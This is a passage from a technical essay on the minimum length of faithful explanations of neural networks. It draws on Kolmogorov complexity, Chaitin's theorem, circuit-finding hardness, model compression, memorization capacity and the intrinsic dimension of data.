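Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, give a simple upper limit for the number of pieces along a straight line through the input space. Within a piece, the input to each unit of the next layer changes linearly, so it can cross zero at most once. A layer of $n$ units can therefore cut each piece into at most $n+1$ pieces, and for layers of widths $n_1,\dots,n_L$ the total is at most

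$$(n_1+1)(n_2+1)\cdots(n_L+1).$$

With five layers of 32 units, this is about 39 million. Actual counts are far below such limits. Hanin and Rolnick found in 2019 that, with standard random starting weights, the average number of pieces along a line grows about linearly with the number of neurons. *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) estimates about 7,000 regions in networks with four layers of 128 units, where the theoretical limit is $4.4\times10^{15}$.

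Qi and colleagues also tested whether training can find functions with many pieces. They trained networks with three equal layers on functions of one input that had a known number of linear pieces. By the formula, 16 pieces require at least five neurons, but the smallest networks that learned such a function to within 0.02 had 144 neurons. No network succeeded on functions with 24 or 32 pieces, even with 192 neurons.

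A low count can also mean that training failed. In another experiment, the same researchers gave points in a square random labels and trained a network with three layers of 32 units to reproduce them. The network started with about 1,150 regions. With 500 points, the number rose to about 4,200, and with 10,000 points, which are much harder to memorize, it fell to about 40. The network had failed to separate the 10,000 points by label. It couldn't have found a simple rule for them, because the labels were random.

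Region counts are also a poor measure of explanation length. Listing a formula for each of the 4,200 regions takes over 12,000 numbers, while the network's hidden layers have only about 2,200 weights and offsets. A zigzag with a million equal teeth has two million linear pieces but can be described in one line. A list of regions therefore gives an upper bound on explanation length but no lower bound, however long the list is.

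### No proof for a particular network

Chaitin (1974), in *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems*, showed that beyond a certain length, it is impossible to prove that a particular network has no shorter description, however closely someone studies it. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference whose proofs a computer can check. For every formal system that proves only true statements, there is a constant $c$ such that the system can't prove $K(s)>c$ for any particular string $s$.

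We can see why from a program that goes through all possible proofs in order until it finds one showing that some string has a complexity above $N$, and then prints that string. The program contains the axioms, a proof checker and the number $N$. Writing down $N$ takes only about $\log_2 N$ bits, so if $N$ is large enough, the program is shorter than $N$ bits. Any string it printed would then have a description shorter than $N$ bits, despite the proof that it has none. Since the system proves only true statements, no such proof exists.

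Chaitin extends the theorem from strings to sets that a program can list, which include the set of a network's input-output pairs. The theorem also covers approximate explanations, because $\kappa_f(\delta)\le K(f)$ and so a proof that $\kappa_f(\delta)>c$ would also prove that $K(f)>c$.

The constant is small enough to matter here. The search program consists mostly of a proof checker and a list of axioms, and for standard set theory, the foundation of nearly all mathematics, these should fit in well under a million bits. Baez (2016), in *Surprises in Logic*, calls the barrier "surprisingly low". For scale, *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, by Aaronson, describes a simple computer with 7,918 internal states that he and Yedidia designed. It runs forever if a certain stronger theory is consistent, but standard set theory can't prove this. Its instructions take about 240,000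 bits.

Standard mathematics can't prove that any particular network, however large, lacks a book-length explanation in an ordinary programming language. By Chaitin's theorem, proving that a network needs all of its $1.12\times10^{11}$ bits would require adding axioms totaling nearly that many bits.

*On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* (Raatikainen, 1998) shows that for any given theory, one can renumber the programs so that the constant in Chaitin's theorem drops to zero. Raatikainen therefore disputes the common view that the constant measures how powerful a theory is. The constant depends on the description language, as complexity itself does, but there is a limit on what the theory can prove in every language.

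The theorem doesn't conflict with the counting arguments. According to nLab, an online mathematics reference, a system may be able to prove that all but finitely many strings have a complexity above $c$, but it can't prove this for any particular string. If someone tosses a coin a billion times, the result almost certainly has no short description, but no one can prove that it has none.

The same barrier limits what Suzuki and Wang's inequality can prove. It forces an explanation to be long only if the environment's probabilities have no short description, and nobody can prove that a particular environment's probabilities need a description longer than a certain length.

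The theorem doesn't apply to lower bounds for restricted formats, such as the bound for decision trees that compute parities, because these formats can't express every short program.

### The training script

Some large networks have short exact descriptions. A training run computes the weights from a program, a set of data and a seed, which is a number from which the computer generates all its "random" choices. If the hardware does the arithmetic in the same order each time, the run always produces the same weights, so the program, data and seed together completely describe the network.

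Describing a language model by its training procedure and data is no shorter than listing its weights, because the training text is normally much longer than the weights. But a chess network can learn by playing against itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did, so the training program generates its own data. If the programming language already includes the usual numerical operations, the rules of chess, the training procedure and the seed fit in a few kilobytes, or tens of thousands of bits, however many weights the network has.

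By the definitions used so far, this script is an excellent explanation, because it is human-sized and faithful everywhere, with no error. But a reader can't use it to predict the network's move without carrying out the training. If that takes $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations, a person doing one per second would need about three trillion years.

*On the intelligibility of the universe* (Chaitin, 2002) defends the thesis that "comprehension is compression" and treats a theory as a program for calculating observations. The training script compresses the chess network enormously, but someone can read every line of it and understand how the network was produced without understanding how the network plays.

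Suzuki and Wang's inequality has the same weakness. A short program can find the best move in any chess position by searching every possible continuation, so the right answers have low complexity and the inequality doesn't require a long explanation.

### Counting the reader's time

The remedy is to limit running time as well as length. The time-bounded complexity of a function is

$$K^t(f)=\min\{\,|p| : p \text{ computes } f(x) \text{ within } t \text{ steps for every input } x\,\}.$$

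If $t$ is large enough for the whole training run, the script still counts as a description. If $t$ allows only for running the finished network once, the script is too slow, and the file of weights may be the shortest description left.

The weights are too slow for a person to use as an explanation, because computing one token with a seven-billion-weight model takes about 14 billion operations, or 440 years at one per second. A table of all inputs and outputs is quick to consult but impossibly long. A time limit cannot make the shortest description shorter, so $K^t(f)\ge K(f)$ and the lower bounds from counting still hold.

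The limit on running time has to be strict. Levin's measure of complexity has no such limit and instead adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. By that measure, $10^{20}$ steps would add only 67 bits to the tens of thousands in the chess script, so the script would still look like an excellent explanation.

Time limits also affect what counts as random. Aaronson's *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity* argues that resource-bounded complexity seems essential for deterministic systems, because they contain only pseudorandomness, not true randomness. A network's starting weights, for example, are all generated from a short seed, but someone with limited time and no access to the seed can't tell them from coin tosses.

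Chaitin's barrier disappears, at least in principle, if explanations must run within a time limit. When there are finitely many inputs, one can run every program of up to $k$ bits for $t$ steps on each input and check whether any matches the network. If none does, this finite calculation proves that no such explanation exists. For book-length explanations, it would mean checking about $2^{4{,}800{,}000}$ programs, so in practice the question stays open unless someone finds a shortcut.

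### Finding an explanation that exists

The same problem arises when searching for a short explanation, not only when trying to rule one out. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies it for circuits, which are subsets of a network's neurons that researchers claim account for some behavior. A circuit is sufficient if it gives the same output as the whole network when all other neurons are removed.

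Suppose we want a sufficient circuit of at most $u$ neurons for one input. We can easily check a proposed circuit by running it once, but finding one is harder, since a network with 1,000 neurons has $2^{1000}$ subsets of neurons. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete, so no method can solve it efficiently for every network unless P = NP, which most researchers doubt.

If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, even checking a proposed circuit can mean searching through all the inputs. Finding the circuit is then among the hardest problems in a class called $\Sigma_2^p$, and these are probably harder still. Requiring faithfulness on every input therefore makes an explanation harder to find as well as longer. The problem remains hard even if the network is shallow or the circuit only has to be close to the smallest size. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits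 on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, by the same three researchers, similarly proves that basic circuit-finding problems are infeasible to solve even approximately.

A weaker goal, finding a sufficient circuit with at least one essential neuron, is easy to reach by removing neurons one at a time until the output for the chosen input changes. The last neuron removed is essential to the sufficient circuit that existed just before its removal. Adolfi and colleagues call such a circuit quasi-minimal, because it may still contain any number of superfluous neurons. They point out that a popular method by Conmy and colleagues (2023) also removes one component at a time, which would explain why it often finds something interesting but not necessarily the smallest circuit, or one that works on other inputs.

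These hardness results also concern the worst case in a class, here multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of network that forms part of every standard transformer. A particular trained network may be much easier to search. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have internal structure that helps the search, though they think the evidence so far is against it. They suggest translating the single-input problem into a kind of logic puzzle that existing software often solves quickly, even though the worst case is hard.

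## How far real trained networks can be compressed

We can't prove that a particular large network has no book-length explanation, but we can look for descriptions of it that are shorter than its file of weights. The length of the shortest one found is an upper bound on the network's complexity.

The safest way to compress a network is to store its weights more efficiently. Many language models use a 16-bit format that gives each weight one bit for its sign, eight for its rough size (the exponent) and seven for its digits. According to *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025), the signs and digits look nearly random, but the exponents carry only about 2.6 bits of information each, because a few values occur far more often than the rest. Using shorter codes for the common exponents removes this waste. *ZipServ* (2026) puts the lower limit for such codes at about 10.6 bits per weight for several popular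 models.

The compressed file describes the network faithfully on every input, because decompressing it restores the original weights exactly. For a model with a billion parameters, the file takes up 10.6 billion bits, equivalent to 2,200 books of plain text.

### A narrower network that works on every input in a region

Some networks can be compressed much further if small errors are acceptable. Wang, Wang and Ziyin (2026) prove in *Width-Independent Compressibility of Deep Neural Networks* that a narrow network can replace a wide one of the same depth while keeping the error below a set tolerance on every input in a bounded region. Their theorem is about one given network, unlike the entropy bounds.

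The proof removes neurons from one layer at a time. If $g_i(x)$ is the output of neuron $i$ when the network's input is $x$, the layer passes on the sum

$$y(x)=\sum_i v_i\,g_i(x),$$

where $v_i$ holds the neuron's outgoing weights. Near $x=0$, a polynomial of degree $k$ closely approximates each $g_i$. With $d$ inputs, such a polynomial has

$$D_k=\binom{d+k}{k}$$

coefficients, so each neuron is nearly equivalent to a list of $D_k$ numbers. At most $D_k$ such lists can be linearly independent. We can therefore keep $D_k$ neurons or fewer, write the list of every other neuron as a weighted sum of theirs, and transfer the outgoing weights accordingly. The narrower layer has exactly the same polynomial as the old one.

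With one input and $k=1$, for example, each neuron looks like a straight line, which is described by two numbers, its height and its slope. Two neurons with different lines can therefore replace a thousand.

Only the parts of the functions that the polynomials miss contribute to the error, which is at most

$$(1+D_k)\,C_0\left(\frac{R}{\rho}\right)^{k+1}.$$

Here $R$ is the radius of the region of inputs, $\rho$ is a radius within which the neurons' power series are guaranteed to converge, and $C_0$ depends on the activation function and the size of the weights. If $R$ is half of $\rho$, each extra order roughly halves the error. An error of $\varepsilon$ therefore requires an order proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so the number of neurons per layer grows like $(\log 1/\varepsilon)^d$. The original width doesn't appear in this formula, although a wider network may have a larger $C_0$.

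Wang and colleagues compress a whole network by starting with the last hidden layer and working backward. Removing neurons from a layer changes its outgoing weights, and in this order those changes never affect a layer that still has to be compressed.

The theorem requires bounded weights, an analytic activation function, and an $R$ smaller than the radius of convergence. The activation functions sigmoid and GELU are analytic, but ReLU isn't, because its slope jumps at zero. The proof also covers only multilayer perceptrons, so it doesn't apply to attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens.

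Wang and colleagues tested the method on a network with two inputs, two outputs and four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. At order 10, each hidden layer shrinks to 66 neurons, which reduces the number of weights from 3.1 million to about 13,000. At 32 bits per weight, that is about 430,000 bits, which would fit easily in a book. With GELU units, the largest error they found among sampled inputs within a distance of 1 was below $10^{-7}$.

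However, that network had random weights, which made its function unusually easy to approximate. In another experiment, they trained five networks with three hidden layers of 512 sigmoid neurons to compute

$$\sin(2x_1)+\tfrac12\cos(3x_2)+\tfrac14x_1x_2$$

on a disk of radius 1. At 66 neurons per layer, the largest difference they found between a trained network and its narrow copy was typically 0.002. For the same networks before training, it was typically $3\times10^{-11}$.

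The trained networks still shrank to a median width of 28 neurons with the squared error on the task rising by no more than 5%. That width leaves 1,737 of 527,361 parameters, and the five results ranged from 21 to 66 neurons. The theorem doesn't guarantee these results because the networks violated its condition on the radius by a factor of at least three, and a search over sampled inputs can miss the worst input. The one-line formula above is a better explanation than the compressed copy, since it predicts the trained networks' outputs with a root-mean-square error of about 0.016.

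The method works well here because there are only two inputs. The number of neurons it may have to keep grows rapidly with the dimension:

| Order $k$ | 2 inputs | 10 inputs | 50 inputs | 784 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 11 | 51 | 785 |
| 3 | 10 | 286 | 23,426 | 81 million |
| 5 | 21 | 3,003 | 3.5 million | 2.5 trillion |
| 10 | 66 | 184,756 | 75 billion | $2.6\times10^{22}$ |

For a 28-by-28 image, matching derivatives up to order three could take 81 million neurons per layer. No practical network has layers that wide, so a real reduction is guaranteed only at order one or perhaps two, where the polynomials are too crude for most networks. The same problem affects the perceptron blocks in a language model, where a block with 4,096 inputs needs up to 8.4 million neurons even at order two.

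Wang and colleagues point out that $d$ can be the number of independent directions in which inputs vary, if that is smaller than the number of coordinates. Published estimates of this number for common image datasets range from about 10 to 50. But the theorem requires the inputs to depend exactly and smoothly on that many numbers, and real images are noisy. Extending it to inputs that only roughly do so is an open problem. Even with such an extension, the guarantee would cover only images that resemble the data.

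There is no matching lower bound on the number of neurons. In 1999, Maiorov and Pinkus constructed an analytic activation function that lets networks of one fixed size approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely. This is the same loophole as in the three-parameter cosine formula.

### Quantizing, pruning and distilling language models

Engineers routinely compress language models to save memory, accepting some change in the outputs. The most common method is quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a few values. *Beyond 4 bits* (2026) describes rounding to four bits as causing almost no loss of performance with the best current methods. Below four bits, simple rounding methods fail abruptly, and at two bits the models answer almost at random. With a more elaborate method, the same paper gets a two-bit model that keeps 90% of the 16-bit model's average accuracy on question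 answering. One bit per weight seems to be too few for this approach. *On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that one-bit models do much worse than expected from the trend between 16 bits and two.

*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compared versions of a 30.5-billion-parameter coding model at precisions from 16 bits down to four. Each version attempted every problem 50 times, with a check on whether the program worked. The best and worst versions differed by at most 2.1 percentage points on three of the four benchmarks and by 4.0 on the fourth.

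Pruning removes weights, neurons or whole layers. Wang and colleagues note that other researchers have deleted rows and columns of weight matrices, and entire layers, from large language models while largely preserving their abilities.

Distillation trains a second network, the student, to imitate the first, the teacher. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) uses it to get the shortest descriptions of trained networks so far. At each training step, the student generates numbered batches of text, using a random-number generator with a known seed. The teacher, which learns from real data, picks one batch so that its picks follow its own distribution of text. The student trains on that batch, and the code records only the batch's number. Anyone with the starting weights, the seed and the list of numbers can repeat the training and recover the student exactly.

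If the student currently assigns probabilities $P$ to texts and the teacher assigns $Q$, recording a choice takes about

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

bits on average. If the teacher is a thousand times likelier than the student to write a typical batch, that is about ten bits, however long the batch is. If the two agree, the choice costs next to nothing. The student therefore pays only for what it still has to learn, while a code that spelled out the training data would also pay for all the unpredictable details of the text.

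Qiu and colleagues get codes of around one bit per parameter for language models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. Bits per parameter fall as the models grow. Among models with the same test loss, the larger ones even had shorter codes in total, although parameter counts differed by a factor of about a hundred. This is direct evidence against judging a network's complexity by its file size.

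As an explanation, though, such a code has the same flaw as the chess network's training script, because using it takes about as much computing as ordinary training. Producing the code can also take impractically long, so Qiu and colleagues calculate its length without writing it out.

For a billion-parameter model, these methods give roughly the following sizes:

| Description | Bits per parameter | Books of plain text | What it preserves |
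|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16-bit weights | 16 | 3,300 | Every output |
| Exact compression | 10.6 | 2,200 | Every output |
| Four-bit weights | 4 | 830 | Most benchmark scores |
| Best two-bit weights | 2 | 420 | About 90% of question-answering accuracy |
| Distilled student's code | about 1 | 210 | Roughly the average loss on test text |

Only the first two are faithful on every input. Researchers judge the others on test data, usually by a score that can hide differences even on that data. Two models that each answer 80% of questions correctly may disagree on as many as 40% of them. None of these results bounds the error on an unusual input, so they can't show how long an explanation with a small worst-case error has to be. Even the shortest description is about two hundred times too long for a person.

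### Memorized facts set a floor

Better compression methods may lower these upper bounds, but not below the amount of information a network has memorized. An exact description of a network needs at least as many bits as the complexity of the facts it has learned minus its total log loss on them, up to small terms, by the argument behind Suzuki and Wang's inequality. Researchers can measure this lower bound by training networks on randomly generated facts, whose complexity is close to the number of random bits drawn. This ignores the short seed that a computer generates the facts from, which a reader doesn't know.

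Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much a network can store by training language models on biographies of invented people. Each person had a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. These details and the pronoun contain about 48 bits per person, not counting the name. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models stored about two bits per parameter, and the facts could be retrieved by asking questions. After 100 exposures, they stored about one bit per parameter.

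In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random data, which has no pattern to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained exactly 704 bits. If a trained model gives a sequence a probability of $2^{-100}$, the sequence can be encoded in 100 bits using the model, so the model must have stored the other 604. They enlarged the training set until the total number of stored bits stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training at 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra digits stored nothing. These figures may understate the true capacity, because training doesn't necessarily find the best weights.

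*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) repeated the test with different lengths of training. A model with 2.2 million parameters stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps and 3.95 after 256,000. The amount stored also depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits per parameter in transformers trained on random labels.

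A faithful explanation of a billion-parameter model filled to capacity needs at least 800 million bits at the lowest of these rates, 2 billion at Allen-Zhu and Li's rate, and 3.6 billion at Morris and colleagues' rate, or between 170 and 750 books. Even the tiny model that Tan and colleagues trained had memorized about 8.7 million bits, nearly two books' worth, so no human-sized text can reproduce everything it learned. As with the million access codes, allowing a small average error over the memorized sequences wouldn't shorten the explanation much.

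Ordinary language models may store far less information than their parameters can hold. The codes of about one bit per parameter show that some models store well below the highest measured capacity. Models generally need repetition to memorize arbitrary details. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model for a single pass over five billion tokens of random strings, it learned very little, and its code was much shorter than that of a model trained on text.

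Rounding a network's weights to four bits can seem harmless because a benchmark that doesn't test rare facts would miss the loss of those facts. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded models that already stored as many facts as they could. At eight bits the models kept all their facts, but at four bits their capacity fell from 2 to 0.7 bits per parameter. The rounding method was an older one, so newer methods may do better.

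Finding a lower bound for an ordinary model requires counting the facts it has learned. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) contains 1,400 questions about facts of varying obscurity, such as the year an institution was founded. Even with a guess at the right era, specifying the exact year takes about nine bits. At that rate, answers to all the questions would establish a lower bound of less than 13,000 bits. It would take about half a million such facts to fill a book. A large model seems easily capable of recalling that many, but nobody has counted them one by one.

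Li found that storing more facts takes more parameters. Across 93 models with published weights, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the share of factual questions answered correctly rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count. Newer models scored no higher on these questions than older ones of the same size. On benchmarks of general ability, by contrast, the number of parameters needed for a given score had been halving about every three and a half months. Better training evidently fits skills into fewer parameters but hasn't done the same for rare facts.

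### Rules and facts

A long description can still be easy to understand if most of it is a list. The earlier example of a million access codes takes twenty books to write out, but anyone can understand "look up the door and give its code" and then find the entry they need. Tan and colleagues' network is similar, since "it continues these random sequences" describes its main skill in one line, and the rest of the description is a list of the sequences.

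So the lower bound from memorization doesn't by itself rule out understanding. A reader could still understand the network if its description splits into a rule short enough for a person to understand and a list of facts that can be looked up one at a time. Each fact would have to affect only the questions it is about. If changing one fact altered the network's behavior on unrelated inputs, a reader would have to study the whole list.

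Some evidence suggests that trained models separate stored facts from reasoning. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reviews studies that trace stored facts mainly to perceptron blocks in the lower and middle layers, and multi-step reasoning to the upper layers. It treats this division as a hypothesis to test.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tested for a split by editing the weights of a seven-billion-parameter model. They broke the weight matrices into components and estimated how sharply the model's loss would rise if each one changed, averaged over about 20 million tokens of text. A component that many inputs share has a large effect on this average, while one that serves only a few passages has a small effect. They then removed the components with small effects from three layers and measured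 how much of its original accuracy the model kept:

| Task | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic and other math | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

The edit nearly eliminated recitation and left logical reasoning intact, so the two must rely on partly different weights. But the model still answered most factual questions. Its accuracy hardly changed on the most common kinds of fact but fell by 78% on the rarest, such as the names of companies' chief executives. Arithmetic suffered even more than factual recall, although it follows rules. In one word problem, the edited model followed the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model either memorized sums or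 uses narrow, specialized components to calculate them. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. It separates widely shared parts of the network from rarely used ones, and this division only roughly matches the one between rules and facts.

Models can also be designed with this separation from the start. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) proposes a base model for common knowledge and reasoning, plus a separate bank of parameters for rare facts. The system fetches only the parameters that the context requires. *Co-LMLM* (2026) goes further by training a language model to look up facts in an external store that people can read and edit. *HRM-Text* (2026) reports strong results on math benchmarks from a compact model that has memorized fewer facts than usual, which suggests that much of reasoning doesn't depend on memorizing so many facts.

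Moving the facts into a readable list would remove the part of the description that provably has to be long, but the rest may still be far too long to read. If 99% of a seven-billion-parameter model stored facts, the 70 million parameters left for the rules would take 280 million bits at four bits each, or 58 books. To fit into one book at that precision, the rules could take up at most 1.2 million parameters, less than 0.02% of the model.

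## Explanations that need to hold only on likely inputs

A network that classifies photographs will never receive most of the images its input format allows, and the people overseeing it may not care what it would do with them. An explanation that is faithful everywhere still has to cover those images. If the explanation only has to be faithful on a distribution, it can skip inputs that never occur and be wrong on inputs that are rare enough.

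### Covering only the data

A 28-by-28 image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, but they don't vary independently. A change in slant or pen thickness changes many pixels at once. The intrinsic dimension of a set of inputs is the number of independent directions in which they vary. Rao measures it by counting the boxes of side $\varepsilon$ needed to cover the data. If this takes about $\varepsilon^{-d_B}$ boxes when $\varepsilon$ is small, the dimension is $d_B$. Covering a square with boxes a hundredth as wide takes 10,000 boxes, while covering a line across it takes about 100, so the square has dimension two and the line has dimension one.

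Theorem 3.17 in Rao says that if the inputs that can occur under a distribution $D$ have dimension $d_B$, the shortest explanation with an average error of at most $\delta$ has length

$$\kappa_f^D(\delta)=O\left(\left(\tfrac1\delta\right)^{d_B}\log\tfrac1\delta\right).$$

The exponent is now the dimension of the data instead of the number of coordinates. The proof uses the cell-by-cell method from the section on metric entropy, but stores a value only for cells that contain data.

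An explanation that needs to hold only on likely inputs can be far shorter. Suppose the network's function is 1-Lipschitz, with distance measured by the largest coordinate difference. If we divide each axis into four cells, the function's value at a cell's center is within 1/8 of its value anywhere else in the cell. Covering all possible inputs takes $4^{784}$ values, or about $10^{472}$. If the data fill only as many cells as a ten-dimensional cube would, $4^{10}$ values are enough, or about 1.05 million, which would fit in a book at three bits each.

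The lower bound falls in the same way, because only tents placed where there is data count toward it. On a ten-dimensional cube of data, some 1-Lipschitz functions still need explanations a million bits long at a tolerance of 0.1.

Although the theorem is about average error, its proof bounds the error at every input that can occur. The whole saving therefore comes from ignoring regions where no inputs occur, not from averaging.

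With straight-line distance, the formula also omits a factor of $(L\sqrt d)^{d_B}$, which is $3\times10^{14}$ for 784 pixels, ten dimensions and $L=1$. If the function isn't Lipschitz, for instance because it jumps from one label to another, Rao replaces it with a Lipschitz function that is close to it. But a close replacement may have to be very steep, and the number of boxes grows with the steepness.

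The largest omission is the information needed to specify where the data lie. A stored value is useless unless the reader knows which box it belongs to. Rao counts the bits for each location as if it had only $d_B$ coordinates, but the boxes lie in a space with 784. With four cells per axis, a location takes two bits per coordinate, or 1,568 bits. The locations of 1.05 million boxes therefore take 1.6 billion bits, or about 340 books.

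A trick can avoid most of this overhead. A fixed scrambling rule assigns every possible box its own random-looking set of positions in a long string of bits, and the parity of the bits at those positions gives one bit of the box's value. The string must satisfy one equation for each box with data, so a string slightly longer than the number of such boxes is almost always enough. Three such strings, one for each bit of a value, hold all the values in a little over three million bits. But nobody could learn anything from reading them, and for a box without data the rule gives a meaningless answer with no sign that anything is wrong.

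One could also count the location of the data as background knowledge, since it is the same for every network that uses the same data. People know what handwritten digits look like, but not in a form that lets them work out which of a million boxes an image belongs to.

### How many dimensions real data have

With four cells per axis, each extra dimension quadruples the number of values, so a few dimensions more or less make a large difference.

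Most methods for estimating the dimension compare distances between neighboring data points. The number of points within a distance $r$ of a given point grows like $r^d$, so in high dimensions the second-nearest neighbor is hardly farther away than the nearest. If $\mu$ is the ratio of the two distances, then under simple assumptions

$$P(\mu>m)=m^{-d}.$$

Half of the points should therefore have a ratio above 2 in one dimension, above 1.07 in ten and above 1.007 in a hundred. The TWO-NN method estimates $d$ from these ratios. Other methods use more neighbors or the angles between them.

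Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, applied five such methods to two classes of image from each of three standard datasets. They also quote earlier estimates by Pope and colleagues. The last column gives the number of values at four cells per axis, from the lowest estimate to the highest:

| Images | Pope and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Values to store |
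|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 7–13 | 12–20 | 16 thousand to $10^{12}$ |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 13–26 | 16–34 | 67 million to $3\times10^{20}$ |
| Larger photographs (ImageNet) | 26–43 | 21–59 | $4\times10^{12}$ to $3\times10^{35}$ |

Only the lower estimates for handwritten digits allow a book-length explanation of every 1-Lipschitz function. A particular network may compute a much simpler function.

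Estimates of intrinsic dimension depend heavily on the method. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) tried eight methods on pictures of a sculpted face that differ only in the lighting and in two directions of camera movement, so the dimension should be three. The estimates ranged from 3.5 to 25.7. For handwritten 1s, they ranged from 7.9 to 84.7. Methods based on image generators give even higher estimates. Huang and colleagues cite a study that found 66 to 152 dimensions for individual digits, where an older method gave about 14.

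The common methods probably underestimate intrinsic dimension. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, show that two of the most popular ones do, and that the gap grows drastically as the true dimension rises. Huang and colleagues generated artificial data with 70 dimensions and varied the overall size of the points, much as contrast varies between photographs. A leading method gave an estimate of 22.8 dimensions, and their corrected version gave 66.7.

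Schulte and Rügamer also point out a contradiction in dimension estimates taken inside networks. Nearly every layer of a standard network is a Lipschitz map, which can't raise the dimension of the data passing through it. Yet almost all studies find that the estimated dimension rises through the early layers. Huang and colleagues' estimates peak at 115 to 248 in networks that classify photographs, although the highest estimate for the photographs themselves was 59. So either the estimates for the photographs are too low or those for the layers are too high.

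The data may not have a single dimension. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, measured the dimension around individual images of 64 by 64 pixels by adding noise and estimating how much of it the best possible denoiser would fail to remove. Noise is hard to remove if the noisy image still looks plausible, so the amount left over indicates how many directions a natural image can vary in. Over a wide range of noise levels, images with plain backgrounds had low dimensions, while densely textured ones came close to the maximum of 4,096. Guth and colleagues conclude that these dimensions are too high to explain how networks escape the curse of dimensionality.

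They also estimate that about $10^{5180}$ of the $10^{9860}$ possible images at this resolution are natural. Natural images are therefore a tiny share of the total, but specifying one still takes more than half as many bits as specifying an arbitrary image.

Estimates for text look more encouraging. In *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025) found intrinsic dimensions of about 8 for scientific writing, 9 for encyclopedia articles and 10.5 for fiction. However, they computed each estimate from the embeddings of a single text, the lists of numbers by which a language model represents its tokens, so the result describes how tokens within a text differ from one another, not how texts differ. They also discarded texts whose estimates were unstable or fell outside the range 2 to 18.

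*Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) comes closer to comparing whole texts, although they are all versions of a single text. Its experiment had language models write variations on a medical text (3,000 at a time for GPT-2) and represented each variation by 768 numbers. One model's variations had between 4 and 32 dimensions, with more when the model chose its words more randomly.

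Other studies measure the dimension of word embeddings or of the model's predictions. *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings* (2025) reports 10 to 30 dimensions for word embeddings with 300 coordinates. *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* (2025) uses next-token predictions and reports a dimension of about 5 for program code. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested the embeddings of four open models and found that the dimension varies too much from token to token for any single figure to be reliable.

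Applying Rao's theorem would require the dimension of the set of all prompts that a model receives, which none of these studies measures. Even a low dimension would help only if similar prompts got similar answers. Two questions that differ only in a person's name can have nearly the same embedding but completely different answers, so the output of a model that answers both correctly must change very steeply between them.

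### Leaving out what is rare

When faithfulness is averaged over inputs, an explanation can skip rare cases as well as regions where no inputs occur. How much simpler this makes the explanation depends on how quickly the probabilities fall off from common cases to rare ones.

Suppose a network has learned a billion facts, and the answer to each is 50 random bits. We number the facts from the most to the least popular, and the explanation lists the first $k$ answers and gets the rest wrong. In one common pattern, the probability that a user asks about fact $i$ is proportional to $1/i$, so the second fact comes up half as often as the first and the hundredth a hundredth as often. The share of questions that the list answers is then roughly $\ln k/\ln N$, where $N$ is the total number of facts. For an average error of $\delta$, the list therefore needs about

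$$k\approx N^{1-\delta}$$

facts. If the probabilities instead fall like $1/i^2$, the error is about $0.6/k$, whatever the total. The exact sums give:

| Questions answered wrongly | Facts needed if popularity falls like $1/i$ | Facts needed if it falls like $1/i^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24,000 | 1 |
| 10% | 119 million | 6 |
| 1% | 808 million | 61 |
| 0.01% | 998 million | 6,079 |

A book of 4.8 million bits holds 96,000 of these answers. In the first case, that is about a hundredth of a percent of the answers stored in the network, but enough to answer 57% of the questions. Reducing the error to 10% takes about 1,200 books, and reducing it to 1% takes 8,400, compared with 10,400 for a complete list. Since the answers follow no rule, no other explanation could be much shorter.

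In the second case, the same book is wrong on only six questions in a million. A network's total knowledge is therefore a poor guide to how long an explanation must be when it only has to be right on average. How often each question is asked matters just as much, and so does the error tolerance. With a long tail of rare questions, a short explanation can cover the first half of the questions asked, while the last tenth accounts for nearly nine tenths of the total length.

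The same calculation works for skills if each skill takes some number of bits to describe and the explanation can leave out skills that people seldom need.

### Explaining one neighborhood at a time

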